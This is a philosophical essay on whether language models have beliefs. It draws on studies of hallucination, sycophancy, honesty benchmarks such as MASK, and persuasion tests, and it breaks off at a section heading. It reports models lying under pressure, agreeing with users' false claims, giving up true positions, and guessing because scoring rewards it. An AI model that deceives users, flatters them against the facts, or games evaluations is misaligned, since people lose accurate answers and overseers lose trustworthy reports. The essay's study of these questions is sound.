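# Attributing belief and irrationality to AI systems that assert falsehoods

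## The problem: a system that says what it seems to know is false

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text and usually trained further to answer as an assistant. Examples include ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These systems answer many questions correctly, but they also state falsehoods, often fluently and with no sign of doubt. Some falsehoods occur because the model lacks information. Others are stranger, because the same model answers correctly when the question is worded differently, or because its internal states seem to distinguish the true answer from the false one it gives.

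When a person behaves like this, we ordinarily explain it by saying that she has changed her mind, is lying, or is fooling herself. All of these explanations attribute beliefs to her, and some also attribute wishes. Philosophers have long disagreed about what makes such attributions correct, even for humans. The disagreement now matters for machines too, because whether a model has lied, for example, depends on whether it has beliefs and what they are.

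### How a language model produces an answer

Developers build an assistant in two stages, pretraining and post-training (Millière and Buckner 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). During pretraining the network processes text from websites, books and articles, often trillions of words. At each point it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), and an algorithm then adjusts the network's numerical weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. During post-training developers train the base model on examples of prompts with good responses, then use people's rankings of its answers to adjust it towards answers that are helpful, honest and harmless. At this stage the most advanced models also learn to write out working, called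 a "reasoning trace", before they answer.

Pretraining rewards a model for matching its training text, whether or not the text is true. Since much of the text is true, the weights come to encode a good deal of correct information, along with the errors that people commonly write down. Post-training does reward accuracy, but only to the extent that the examples and rankings favour it, and a person ranking two answers may prefer the more agreeable one.

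In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) use the phrase "Mike Trout plays for the" to explain how a language model produces an answer. The model splits the phrase into tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a series of layers (60 in the model they tested), and each layer updates every token's list based on the tokens before it. The model then uses the last token's final list to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and "Angels" may get the highest. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure. The intermediate numbers are the model's activations, and researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier, to read a property such as the truth of a sentence from them.

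The model usually picks each token partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. The prompt matters at least as much. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a response can depend on anything in the prompt, and even on what the prompt leaves out. Adding the user's opinion to a question therefore gives the model a different input.

### How models come to state falsehoods

Some falsehoods that AI systems assert are copies of human ones. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. They called a false answer an "imitative falsehood" if it was likely given the training text. When asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, answered that you may develop arthritis. The best model answered 58 percent of the questions truthfully, compared with 94 percent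 for a human participant. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones, as one would expect if they were better at learning what people write, including their mistakes. These figures are now out of date, and post-training has since reduced this kind of error. They also never measured how often models err in ordinary use, since Lin and her co-authors had dropped from part of the set the questions that GPT-3 consistently got right. The mechanism still matters because a model that repeats a common myth looks much like a person who picked it up from others and sincerely believes it.

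Guessing looks different from saying what one seems to know is false. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, in July, June and January. The correct date is in autumn. Researchers call such confident, plausible falsehoods hallucinations. It would be odd to say that the model believed any of the three dates, given how readily it gave another.

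The explanation that Kalai and colleagues give begins with pretraining, and it holds even if the training text contains no errors at all. Take the task of telling valid statements from errors, in a mix that is half training text and half random errors. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this task: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They prove that

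rate of false output ≥ 2 × (rate of misclassification) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements and δ measures the model's miscalibration, which pretraining tends to make small. The factor of two comes from the mix. An error that wrongly passes as valid has a probability above 1/|E| in the model's output, but it makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the mix. For birthdays |V|/|E| is small as well, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. And birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out a date that was missing from its training text. In a simplified version of this setting, if 20 percent of the birthday facts in the training text appear there exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20 percent of them wrong.

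Post-training could in principle replace these guesses with "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that it does so only in part, because most of the tests developers use to judge their models give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, and an admission of ignorance earns none. So guessing raises the average score however small *p* is, as it does for a student in an exam without penalties. They propose stating a penalty in the question. If a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, the average gain from answering is *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*.

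Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested this on four leading models of late 2025 in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*. When a wrong answer lost three or nine points and the prompt made this clear, all four scored below zero, which is worse than never answering. This is good evidence of overconfidence but weaker evidence about its cause, because they did not retrain any of the models under different grading. For the cause, they rely on the argument about incentives and on a survey which found that most popular tests grade in a way that creates those incentives.

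How often models get facts wrong today depends heavily on the questions. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a hard test of factual recall, the most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.1, answers 68 percent correctly. The test also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. The lowest is 4 percent, for Gemini 4 Argon. When the test launched, the lowest rate was 28 percent, though on a different set of questions (Artificial Analysis 2025). Claude Fable 5.1 ranks third on the net score, with 46. If that score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its scale suggests, the model answered about 22 percent of the questions wrongly, or roughly two thirds of those it failed to get right. High accuracy evidently doesn't guarantee a low hallucination rate. None of these numbers is an error rate for everyday conversation,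 where the questions are mostly easier.

A model may also assert a falsehood because of sycophancy, its tendency to agree with what its user says or seems to want. To measure sycophancy, researchers can ask questions neutrally, ask them again with the user's mistaken belief attached, and count how many answers change. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) separates two kinds of change, from a correct answer to an incorrect one and from "uncertain" to an incorrect one. This is the right distinction, since a model that was uncertain had no correct answer to abandon. But a model can also agree because the user is right. In an example from *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), the user believes that 18 − 12 is 6 and the model agrees, which is genuine agreement. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) defines sycophancy in the strict sense as agreement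 with a claim that the model knows to be false. This definition is useful, but using the word "knows" assumes that models have beliefs.

Models assert other falsehoods because they are asked or pressured to. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests honesty by putting models in situations that push them towards a false statement, and it reports that the leading models among the 30 it covered readily lied. The benchmark has more than 1,500 cases of six kinds, which *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists. In some, the operator's standing instructions privately give the model the facts and encourage it to tell the user a false story. Others press the model to misreport a well-known fact or to stand by a falsehood it produced earlier. The rest ask it to invent statistics, write disinformation, or continue a draft that already contains falsehoods.

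Finally, a model can speak in a role. If a user asks for a story and a character in it declares that the Earth is flat, nobody is deceived, so Kalai and colleagues exempt requested fiction from their complaint. Sometimes it is less clear whether a model is speaking in a role. When Lin and colleagues asked GPT-3 what rules all artificial intelligences currently follow, it answered with the Three Laws of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's stories, although the question had not asked for a story. Whether an assistant's everyday answers are themselves a kind of role-play is disputed.

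### Belief, assertion and lying

A belief is a state of taking something to be true. Theories agree on this but differ on what makes a state count as a belief. A desire is a state that sets a goal and, together with beliefs, explains what an agent does. For example, someone who wants to stay dry and believes that it is raining takes an umbrella. Credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition, from 0 to 1, so a person can have a credence of 0.7 in rain without believing outright that it will rain.

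A model's output probabilities apply to tokens, so they don't directly measure its credences. A probability of 0.9 for the token "No" partly reflects how answers tend to begin. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Keeling and Street that there is no reliable way to infer, from the probability of words, confidence in the claim they express.

To assert something is to put it forward as true, so an actor speaking a line or a person asking a question is not asserting anything. Here, "assertion" covers any statement that a model presents to its user as true, and leaves open whether the model has beliefs or intentions. Some philosophers would say that only a creature with beliefs and intentions can assert, but adopting that definition would settle much of the question of whether models have beliefs before examining it.

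Whether a false assertion is a lie depends on what the speaker believes. Suppose a man tells a traveller that the last train leaves at ten, when it left at nine. If he misread the timetable, he made an honest mistake. If he had no idea and picked a likely hour, he was bluffing, which is careless and perhaps dishonest, but he did not say something he believed was false. He lied only if he believed that the train did not leave at ten. (Many philosophers add that he must have meant to deceive.) His words and the facts are the same in all three cases. *The MASK Benchmark* applies the same distinction to models. It defines accuracy as a match between a model's beliefs and the facts, and honesty as a match between its statements and its beliefs. A model that sincerely repeated a myth would therefore be inaccurate but honest.

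So anyone who accuses a model of lying has to say what it believes, and asking it is not enough. *The MASK Benchmark* first elicits a belief, then checks whether the model contradicts it under pressure. But Levinstein and Herrmann object to relying on such reports, because a model can answer questions about its beliefs without drawing on any inner record of them. It only has to produce an answer that is reasonable by the standards of its training. The answer given without pressure may be better evidence than the one given under pressure, but it is still only another output.

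### The knuckle case

The following case is hypothetical, and no experiment has produced it in exactly this form. A user asks a model whether cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis, and the model says it does not. In a new conversation, the user asks the same question but adds that her doctor is sure it does. This time the model says it does. Researchers then run a probe on the model's activations, and the probe classifies the second answer as false.

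The weights are the same in both conversations, and only the prompt differs. A doctor's opinion is some evidence about arthritis, so the second answer, on its own, might be an ordinary change of mind. The probe's reading counts against that if the probe really detects what the model takes to be true. Actual results are more mixed. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) studied models that agreed with a user's wrong suggestion. In a model built on Meta's Llama, probes of the activations outperformed a reading of the text alone by 15.2 percentage points. In another model, Falcon, the agreement may have been mostly a matter of wording, with little for a probe to detect.

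At least six verdicts on the knuckle case are possible.

- The model believes the falsehood. In the second conversation it takes knuckle-cracking to cause arthritis, and the probe has picked up something other than belief.
- It believes the truth and lies. The first answer and the probe both show what it believes, and the second answer contradicts it.
- It is akratic, that is, it goes against its own judgement. In practical akrasia it would judge, at that very moment, that correcting the user was best, and intentionally agree with her all the same. In epistemic akrasia it would believe that cracking causes arthritis while also believing that its evidence does not justify this.
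- It thinks wishfully. It wants the user, or her doctor, to be right, and the wish causes the belief without giving any reason for it.
- Its beliefs are partitioned. One group of beliefs guides the neutral answer and another guides the answer to this user, and nothing brings the two together.
- It has no beliefs. Training has produced a system whose output varies with the prompt, and "believes" and "lies" are at best figures of speech for what it does.

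Only the last of these is incompatible with all the others. Some of the others can occur together, since a wish, for instance, might keep two groups of beliefs apart.

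## Belief as a pattern in behaviour

To decide among these six verdicts for a person, we would ask her more questions, watch what she does about her own knuckles, and choose the account that makes the most sense of her answers and actions, without looking inside her head. Some philosophers think this is more than a practical shortcut. They hold that how someone behaves and would behave determines what she believes, so nothing hidden inside her could overturn a good enough reading of her behaviour. Two theories of this kind matter most for language models. Interpretationism is the view that a system has the beliefs and desires that the best rationalising reading of its behaviour assigns to it. Dispositionalism is the view that to believe something is to be disposed to act, react and perhaps feel as a believer would.

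### Davidson's interpreter

In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), the philosopher Donald Davidson imagines someone trying to understand speakers of an unknown language. The speakers accept a sentence as true because of both what it means and what they believe. If the interpreter knew either the meaning or the belief, he could work out the other, but he starts with neither.

Davidson starts from the observation that an interpreter can often tell that a speaker holds a sentence true before understanding the sentence. Suppose Kurt holds "Es regnet" true on Saturday at noon, when it is raining near him. The interpreter finds that Kurt and his neighbours accept this sentence when it is raining around them and reject it when it isn't. Assuming that they are mostly right about the weather around them, the interpreter concludes that "Es regnet" is true, when someone says it, if and only if it is raining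 near that person.

To interpret a whole language, the interpreter begins with logic. He looks for words that work like "not", "and" and "all" by noting which sentences people accept together and which they never accept together, and so reads his own logic into their speech. Next he interprets sentences like "Es regnet", which people accept or reject depending on their surroundings. Last, he uses the words he has already worked out to interpret the sentences that people disagree about or accept regardless of their surroundings.

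Davidson's interpreter starts from the principle of charity, the rule that an interpreter must take a speaker to be largely right and consistent. Davidson thought interpretation requires this rule. Without it, Kurt's "Es regnet" could just as well mean that the weather is dry, if Kurt were always wrong about the weather, and no evidence would count against that reading.

Davidson also concluded that error makes sense only against a background of true belief. In *Thought and Talk* (1975) he asks whether some of the ancients really believed that the earth was flat. If they believed none of what we know about the earth, such as that it is a large, solid body circling a hot star, it is doubtful that their belief was about the earth. Other, mostly true beliefs are needed to fix what a false belief is about. The false answer in the knuckle case is about knuckles only if the model gets a good deal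 right about them, for instance that they are joints and that arthritis affects joints. So frequent false statements don't show that a model has no beliefs, provided that truths far outnumber them.

### Dennett's intentional stance

Daniel Dennett, another American philosopher, described three ways to predict what a thing will do: from its physics, from what it is designed to do (if someone designed it), or by treating it as an agent with beliefs and desires, which he called the intentional stance. His example in *Intentional Systems* (1971) is a chess computer. Its opponent could not work through its circuits or program during a game, so she does better to assume that it knows the position, wants to win and will pick a sensible move.

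*True Believers* (1981) describes a method for predicting a thing's behaviour. The predictor treats the thing as rational and works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then what it ought to want. The predictor then expects it to do whatever serves those wants if those beliefs are true. Dennett held that anything whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the full sense.

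By default, the interpreter assumes that the system believes the truths that it has had the chance to learn and that matter to it. Dennett thought that a false belief needs a special explanation, and that this explanation will consist mostly of true beliefs. For example, if a traveller misses the last train because a stranger lied to her, she still heard him correctly and was right that he was talking about trains. Some of the falsehoods that models assert have this kind of explanation. The myth about knuckles was common in GPT-3's training text, so an interpreter can say where the false belief came from, much as he could for a person who had heard the myth from her grandmother. Philosophers also dispute whether belief requires as much rationality as Davidson and Dennett assumed.

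### Davidson's doubts about machines

Davidson did not think that conversation alone could show that a machine has thoughts. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. In *Turing's Test* (1990), Davidson accepted that outward evidence is the right kind, but objected that this test hides too much of it. The interrogator sees the machine's words but not the objects and events that prompt them, which Davidson thought give words their meaning. Kurt's interpreter could understand him because of the rain. Without it, he would know only which of Kurt's sentences go with which others.

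Davidson required a speaker to have a history of causal contact with the things they talk about. The speaker and an interpreter must also share this contact, responding to the same rain, for example, and to each other's responses. A model trained only on text has never encountered rain or a knuckle, so by this standard its fluent answers about knuckles are not yet evidence that it has beliefs about them.

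One reply is that people also talk about things they have never encountered. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) describes the standard account, on which we can refer to Shakespeare because a chain of speakers connects our use of the name to the poet. One could argue that training text connects a model to him in the same way. I think this answers only part of Davidson's demand. A person who borrows the name "Shakespeare" learned many other words from things she saw and touched, whereas a text-only model borrows all its words. Models that take images or control robots have more of the contact that Davidson asked for, though it is unclear how much is enough.

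### Names that models invent

Lederman and Mahowald's argument for beliefs in language models starts from the opposing view. The psychologist Alison Gopnik holds that a language model is a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press, which passes on what people have written and adds no ideas of its own. If so, its words have meaning only because the human originals did, just as the words on a photocopy do. Lederman and Mahowald first defend this view against the objection that models write new sentences. They imagine a program that swaps the names in sentences at random and prints "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The sentence is new and false, but it gets its meaning from human writing, which supplied both the words and the pattern.

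New names are harder to explain this way. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up an unrelated name for that person and state true facts under the new name. It described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. This is evidently Robespierre, but presumably nobody had called him Marion Starlight before, so the name can't have got its reference from the training text. Lederman and Mahowald also propose asking a model to draw a new picture out of typed characters and name its parts, so the things named would also be new.

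Perhaps the reference comes from some other person. Lederman and Mahowald consider the people who gave feedback in training, but they expect that a model without such feedback could do the same. The reference might come from the developers' intentions, but the same network built for another purpose would seem to mean the same thing by the name. It might also come from the user who wrote the prompt, but a randomly generated prompt could have the same wording without anyone having written it. They think the reader is the most promising answer for Gopnik's side. They raise what they call a preliminary worry, that a reader can also make sense of a sentence the wind happens to blow into sand, even though that sentence means nothing.

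It is simpler to suppose that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre, and this also predicts how it would answer further questions about her. For an interpretationist, such an explanation is direct evidence of real attitudes. Lederman and Mahowald say that behaviour is "well explained" by beliefs and desires, roughly, when the explanation is sufficiently simpler than its rivals and makes sufficiently accurate predictions across a wide enough range of possible circumstances. By this test, a desire to reach the ground does not explain an apple's fall well, because it predicts no better than gravity and usually worse. Beliefs and desires do explain why a person buys coffee, since an explanation in terms of her cells would be vastly more complicated and hardly more accurate.

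Their conclusion doesn't require anyone to accept interpretationism outright. To use illustrative numbers, someone might have a credence of 0.3 in interpretationism and think the chance that models have beliefs is 0.4 if interpretationism is true and 0.1 if it is false. Her overall credence that models have beliefs is then 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.19. If she raises the 0.4 to 0.8 because of the invented names and changes nothing else, the total becomes 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. Someone with no credence in interpretationism has no reason to change her overall credence.

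The evidence is thin. Lederman and Mahowald rely on an illustrative answer from GPT-4, did not check that the name was new, and assume that models can do the picture task. The example also supports an intention about a name more directly than a belief about any disputed fact. The same form of argument can still be applied to falsehoods, by asking which beliefs would best explain all of the model's output on the subject.

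### Quasi-belief

A common complaint about interpretationism is that it ascribes mental states too freely. DeVita argues in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that it ascribes them to artificial systems that don't have them. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, avoids this dispute by keeping the interpreter's method and dropping the claim that it reveals real beliefs. On his account, a system has a quasi-belief that *p* if its behaviour is interpretable, under an appropriate scheme, as that of something that believes *p*. An interpretationist would say that this is belief. Chalmers leaves that open, which is useful for someone who only wants to know, say, whether a model takes itself to be writing code for Linux or Windows.

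The essay *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) objects that ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about its user. But Lederman and Mahowald's standard rules this out if we also apply it to quasi-desires. ELIZA mostly turned the user's words back into questions, and a short list of its rules predicts its replies better than any desire would. The essay also argues that we must eventually decide whether a model has a belief or only a quasi-belief. This seems right when we ask whether a model lied, since lying, as ordinarily defined, requires a real belief.

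Chalmers expects the objection that models are too unstable to have even quasi-beliefs. He replies that a core of consistency is enough to attribute many quasi-beliefs to a model, even if it has none on some subjects. He also argues that we are best understood as talking to a quasi-agent bound to a single conversation thread, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. The two answers in the knuckle case come from separate conversations, so on this view they come from two quasi-agents. One can quasi-believe that cracking knuckles is harmless and the other that it causes arthritis, without either contradicting itself.

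### Dispositionalism and belief*

Dispositionalists define belief without an interpreter. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, compares a belief to a personality trait. Being an extravert consists in a pattern of acting and reacting, whatever in the person's brain produces that pattern. In the same way, to believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to be disposed to say so, to refuse to wear them, to feel revolted on seeing them, to think less of a friend's taste for wearing them, and so on. Each disposition holds only other things being equal, so a believer may keep quiet in front of a sensitive friend who has just bought a pair.

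Schwitzgebel calls his view "superficialism" because it makes belief depend on these surface facts and not on brain states or the mind's deeper workings. He imagines an alien whose insides are as different from ours as possible but who recoils from plaid dungarees, never buys them and judges people who do. Most of us would say that the alien finds the dungarees hideous, but we would not say this of a creature with insides like ours that had none of these tendencies. He adds that we care what people believe because we care what they will do, feel and infer. If we learned that a friend's behaviour and feelings came from a very unusual inner mechanism, we would still need a word for what she has in common with everyone else, and "belief" would do. Unlike Davidson, he also thinks that a thing's causal history doesn't matter unless it couldn't have the right dispositions without that history.

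Schwitzgebel's surface includes conscious experience, such as feelings of surprise and doubt or a sentence going through one's head. These are part of what we want to know when we ask what someone thinks. So a system with no conscious experience could at best be a borderline believer, even if it behaved perfectly. But Schwitzgebel expects no agreement about whether machines are conscious, and he thinks that people will need a way of talking about them in the meantime. He therefore defines "belief*", pronounced with or without the asterisk, which leaves experience out. A language model might have the belief* that *P* if:

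- it consistently states *P*, or something to the same effect, when someone asks about *P* directly;
- it often states *P* when *P* bears on something else it is writing;
- it rarely denies *P*, claims not to know, or denies what plainly follows from *P* and its other beliefs*;
- it commonly draws the obvious conclusions from *P* when they matter to what it is about to write;
- all this stays fairly stable unless it meets new evidence against *P*.

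The models Schwitzgebel tried in early 2025 did not generally meet these conditions. He asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It first answered iron and gave iron's atomic number as 27, then listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and finally answered cobalt. He concluded that it probably had no belief* about which element was correct. When asked about the capital of France, models answered consistently and drew the right inferences, so he thought it reasonable to describe them as having a belief* about it. The models have since changed, but judging belief* one subject at a time does not depend on any particular model.

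Mixed cases arise for people too. Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, describes people who sincerely say that all races are intellectually equal but are disposed to act as if they were not. He thinks it is not quite right to say either that they believe in equality or that they don't. These are "in-between" cases of believing, and he argues in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* that handling them well is a particular strength of dispositionalism. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, deny that his version improves on older forms of the theory. The term "in-between" may describe these people without explaining them, but it avoids a false choice between belief and disbelief, since someone whose dispositions are mixed may have no hidden, settled opinion.

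### Measuring belief by neutral answers

*The MASK Benchmark* measures a model's beliefs through its behaviour. Most cases concern a checkable proposition, such as that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 percent (it was 11.4 percent). The researchers ask the model about it three times in neutral terms, and for yes-or-no propositions they add two indirect questions. Consistent answers count as the model's belief. If the answers conflict, the researchers record "no belief" and don't count anything the model says on the matter as a lie. They compare any belief they find with what the model says under pressure, for example in a press statement or a grant proposal. Another language model classifies all the answers.

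The researchers wanted to see whether the model would misstate its beliefs, so they avoided prompts that claim new evidence, since these might change those beliefs. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* notes that they ask no neutral questions when the prompt itself supplies the facts. In those cases they assume that the model believes what the prompt tells it.

Among ten models the researchers list, the share of cases in which the model lied ranged from 26.6 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0 percent for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 44.5 percent. None was explicitly honest in more than 46 percent of cases, because models also often evaded the question or had no consistent belief. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates don't describe current ones. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87)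 but less honest (−0.60). Larger models also passed the consistency checks more often, which on a behavioural theory is a reason to attribute more beliefs to them.

The best reason to count the neutral answer as the belief, rather than the answer under pressure, is that pressure can explain why a system that believes the truth would state a falsehood, while nothing about a plain question seems to explain why a system that believes the falsehood would state the truth. We reason the same way about a friend who tactfully praises someone's plaid dungarees. The reasoning is less secure for models, because training rewards correct answers to plain factual questions, so the neutral setting has incentives too.

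*The MASK Benchmark* offers some further support for reading a model as believing one thing and saying another. After GPT-4o answered, the researchers asked a follow-up question, meant to remove the pressure, which was in effect whether its answer had been true. Its replies agreed with their verdict, honest or lying, in 83.6 percent of cases. But their definition of a lie also requires an intent to mislead, which they built into the scenarios and did not test for. A model that took such a prompt as an invitation to play a part could still be counted as lying, although the researchers tried to exclude obvious role-play.

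### Do any of a model's positions hold firm?

In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) pressed models throughout a whole conversation. They call a belief "core" if so much else depends on it that a person protects it even when she can't answer an argument against it. They tested five candidates: that the Earth is not flat, that the Moon landings happened, that evolution is true, that Madrid is the capital of Spain and that 2 + 2 = 4. They used eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026, with five fresh conversations for each model and proposition.

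In each conversation, the researchers asserted the falsehood, the model rejected it, and the researchers tried to persuade the model without offering any evidence about the claim. They argued that the model only repeats its training data and so knows nothing, appealed to friendship and trust, used its earlier concessions against it, and criticised the way it argued. A model "capitulated" if it endorsed the falsehood or openly suspended judgement, but not if it admitted uncertainty while still affirming the truth.

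Every model eventually gave in. The October 2025 models typically did so within three to eight turns, and Sokol and colleagues report that appeals to the relationship were enough for all eight. Some newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted the opening moves but later gave in to arguments that a system trained on data can't justify its own reasoning or, in the most resistant cases, to a running commentary on their debating tactics. One newer DeepSeek model gave in more easily, declaring that the Earth is flat when asked to take a risk "just between us".

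These results show that capitulation can happen but not how often, because one capitulation in five runs is enough to count. The published results also do not separate endorsing a falsehood from suspending judgement. Sokol and colleagues write in their methods that a run stops at the first capitulation, but in the caption to their results they write that every conversation continues for 20 turns. This matters because a model that returns to the truth one turn later has different dispositions from one that stays with the falsehood.

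Sokol and colleagues did not test people, and people also do some of what they count as failure. A philosophy student may concede in a seminar that she can't prove she has hands and still use them to pick up her pen. But none of the models, at the point where it capitulated, took the obvious option of admitting that it couldn't answer the argument and keeping the belief anyway. Sokol and colleagues conclude only that the models did not treat these propositions as core beliefs under the conditions tested. The models may still have believed them in the ordinary way, since most of what people believe isn't core either. When a model gives up its position on the shape of the Earth with no evidence against it, that counts against belief* only under the last of Schwitzgebel's conditions, and it took a determined and adaptable opponent to make the models do so.

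### What the two theories make of the knuckle case

An interpretationist would look for the reading that makes the best sense of both of the model's answers. The doctor's opinion may have changed the model's mind. Or the model may have believed the truth throughout and said the opposite to agree with the user, which assumes that it has something like a desire to agree. Charity doesn't settle which reading is right, because the first gives the model a false belief with an understandable source, while the second gives it a true belief and an insincere assertion.

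More behaviour could help to show whether the model was giving weight to medical expertise or just agreeing with the user. If she credits the same opinion to her six-year-old nephew, a model that was giving weight to expertise should go back to saying that cracking is harmless, while one that was just agreeing may well agree again. She could also ask the model, after its false answer, to write an encyclopedia entry on knuckles for strangers. A model that had changed its mind should repeat the claim about arthritis there, while one that had only been agreeing with her has less reason to. This second test is weaker, since a model may repeat a claim simply because it already appears in the conversation.

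A dispositionalist would ask the same questions without assuming that one reading must be correct. The false answer alone doesn't rule out the belief* that cracking is harmless, since the last condition allows for new evidence and the doctor's view is evidence of a sort. If the nephew's view had the same effect, the model would fail that condition. If it still stated the truth to most users and drew the right conclusions from it, it would be an in-between case even of belief*. For belief proper, Schwitzgebel would add that a model without conscious experience can be at most an in-between case on any subject.

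The probe classified the second answer as false. Because the probe's reading isn't behaviour, on both theories it matters only as evidence of what the model would say or do elsewhere.

### Too many readings

The main objection to both theories is that a model's behaviour can be interpreted in several ways equally well, especially when it shifts with the wording of a question. Sokol and colleagues acknowledge that this applies to their own results. A model that ends up saying the Earth is flat may have lost a belief, but it may also be humouring the user, following instructions, reasoning from a supposition or losing track of what it said before. They told the models not to treat the claim as hypothetical and excluded answers that were openly hypothetical or accommodating, but a model could still have been pretending without saying so.

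Part of the reply is that people's words are ambiguous in the same way. Davidson describes a friend who watches a ketch sail past and admires the "yawl", a boat that differs in the position of its smaller mast. He may have misjudged the boat, or he may use "yawl" for what others call a ketch. His remark fits both readings, but we can also check how well he could see the boat and what he says about the next one. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* defends severe behavioural testing of language models across many contexts, and argues that methods which map a model's inner states directly onto notions like belief are too fragile without such testing. On this reply, the knuckle case seems undecidable mainly because it contains only two answers.

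More testing won't settle every tie between rival interpretations. Davidson accepted this and compared such interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which record the same temperatures in different numbers. But "it changed its mind" and "it lied" seem to describe different facts, since we would blame the model's makers for different things in each case. If the two readings agreed about what the model would do in every circumstance, an interpretationist would have to say that there is no fact about which of them is true, and critics find that hard to accept.

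I think the objection is strongest when a model's answers follow no pattern. If its answer about knuckles and arthritis changed with the user's punctuation, or with the order of two irrelevant sentences, no set of beliefs and desires would predict its answers more simply than a list of them would. By Lederman and Mahowald's standard, beliefs would then explain its behaviour poorly, and an interpretationist should conclude that it has no belief on that subject. The model could still have beliefs about other subjects, such as that Paris is the capital of France.

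## Belief as an inner state that represents the world

Representationalism is the view that believing something means having an inner state that has that content and plays the right causal role. On this view, what the model in the knuckle case believed when it gave its second answer depends on what was happening inside it, and what a model says can differ from what it believes. The two main readings of the case are that the model changed its mind and that it lied. Even if both predicted exactly the same behaviour, a representationalist could still hold that only one of them is true.

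The example of a spy shows the appeal of this view. She has lived under a false name for thirty years and has never let her real name slip, yet she knows what it is. A dispositionalist can reply that she would give her real name if she were safe, but she would give it because she already believes it is hers. If the belief explains the disposition, it is natural to identify the belief with whatever inside her would produce the answer.

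There is also a practical argument for looking inside language models. Davidson allowed his interpreter to use only behaviour as evidence. In 1974 the philosopher David Lewis gave the interpreter every physical fact about a man called Karl and asked what Karl believes and wants. Nobody has all those facts about a person, but as Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, researchers can know nearly all the corresponding facts about an AI system, including its weights and activations.

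Some of the best ways of finding out what people believe don't work on models. For example, economists can pay a person to reveal her credence in a claim. They ask her to announce a number *x*, then pay her 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − *x*² if it is false. If her real credence is *p*, she expects to receive 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*x* − *p*)² dollars, which is highest when she announces *p*. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, observe that a model can't receive the money and may not care about it. But researchers can change any number inside a model and restart it from the same state as often as they like.

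### How a probe works

The usual tool for finding beliefs inside a model is a probe. In the procedure Levinstein and Herrmann describe, researchers first collect statements they are sure are true or false, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "Rome is the name of a country" (false), and label them. They run each statement through the model and record the list of numbers for its last token at one chosen layer. They use the last token because only its numbers can reflect the whole statement.

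The probe receives only these numbers, not the statement, and returns a figure between 0 and 1. An algorithm adjusts the probe, but not the model, until the probe's figures are close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. The researchers then test the probe on new statements, preferably about a different subject.

The simplest probes multiply each number in a model's activations by a weight and add up the results. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe measures how far a statement's activations lie along it. If true and false statements separate along a direction, researchers call it a truth direction.

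A successful probe shows that someone can work out from a model's activations whether a statement is true, but not that the model does so. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a man who forecasts share prices by asking his uncle, who is always wrong, and predicting the opposite. The man's forecasts are accurate and come entirely from what his uncle says, but they aren't the uncle's beliefs. The uncle buys shares based on his own bad predictions. Similarly, a probe could use a model's activations to identify true statements without revealing what the model believes.

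### Othello-GPT and five conditions on representation

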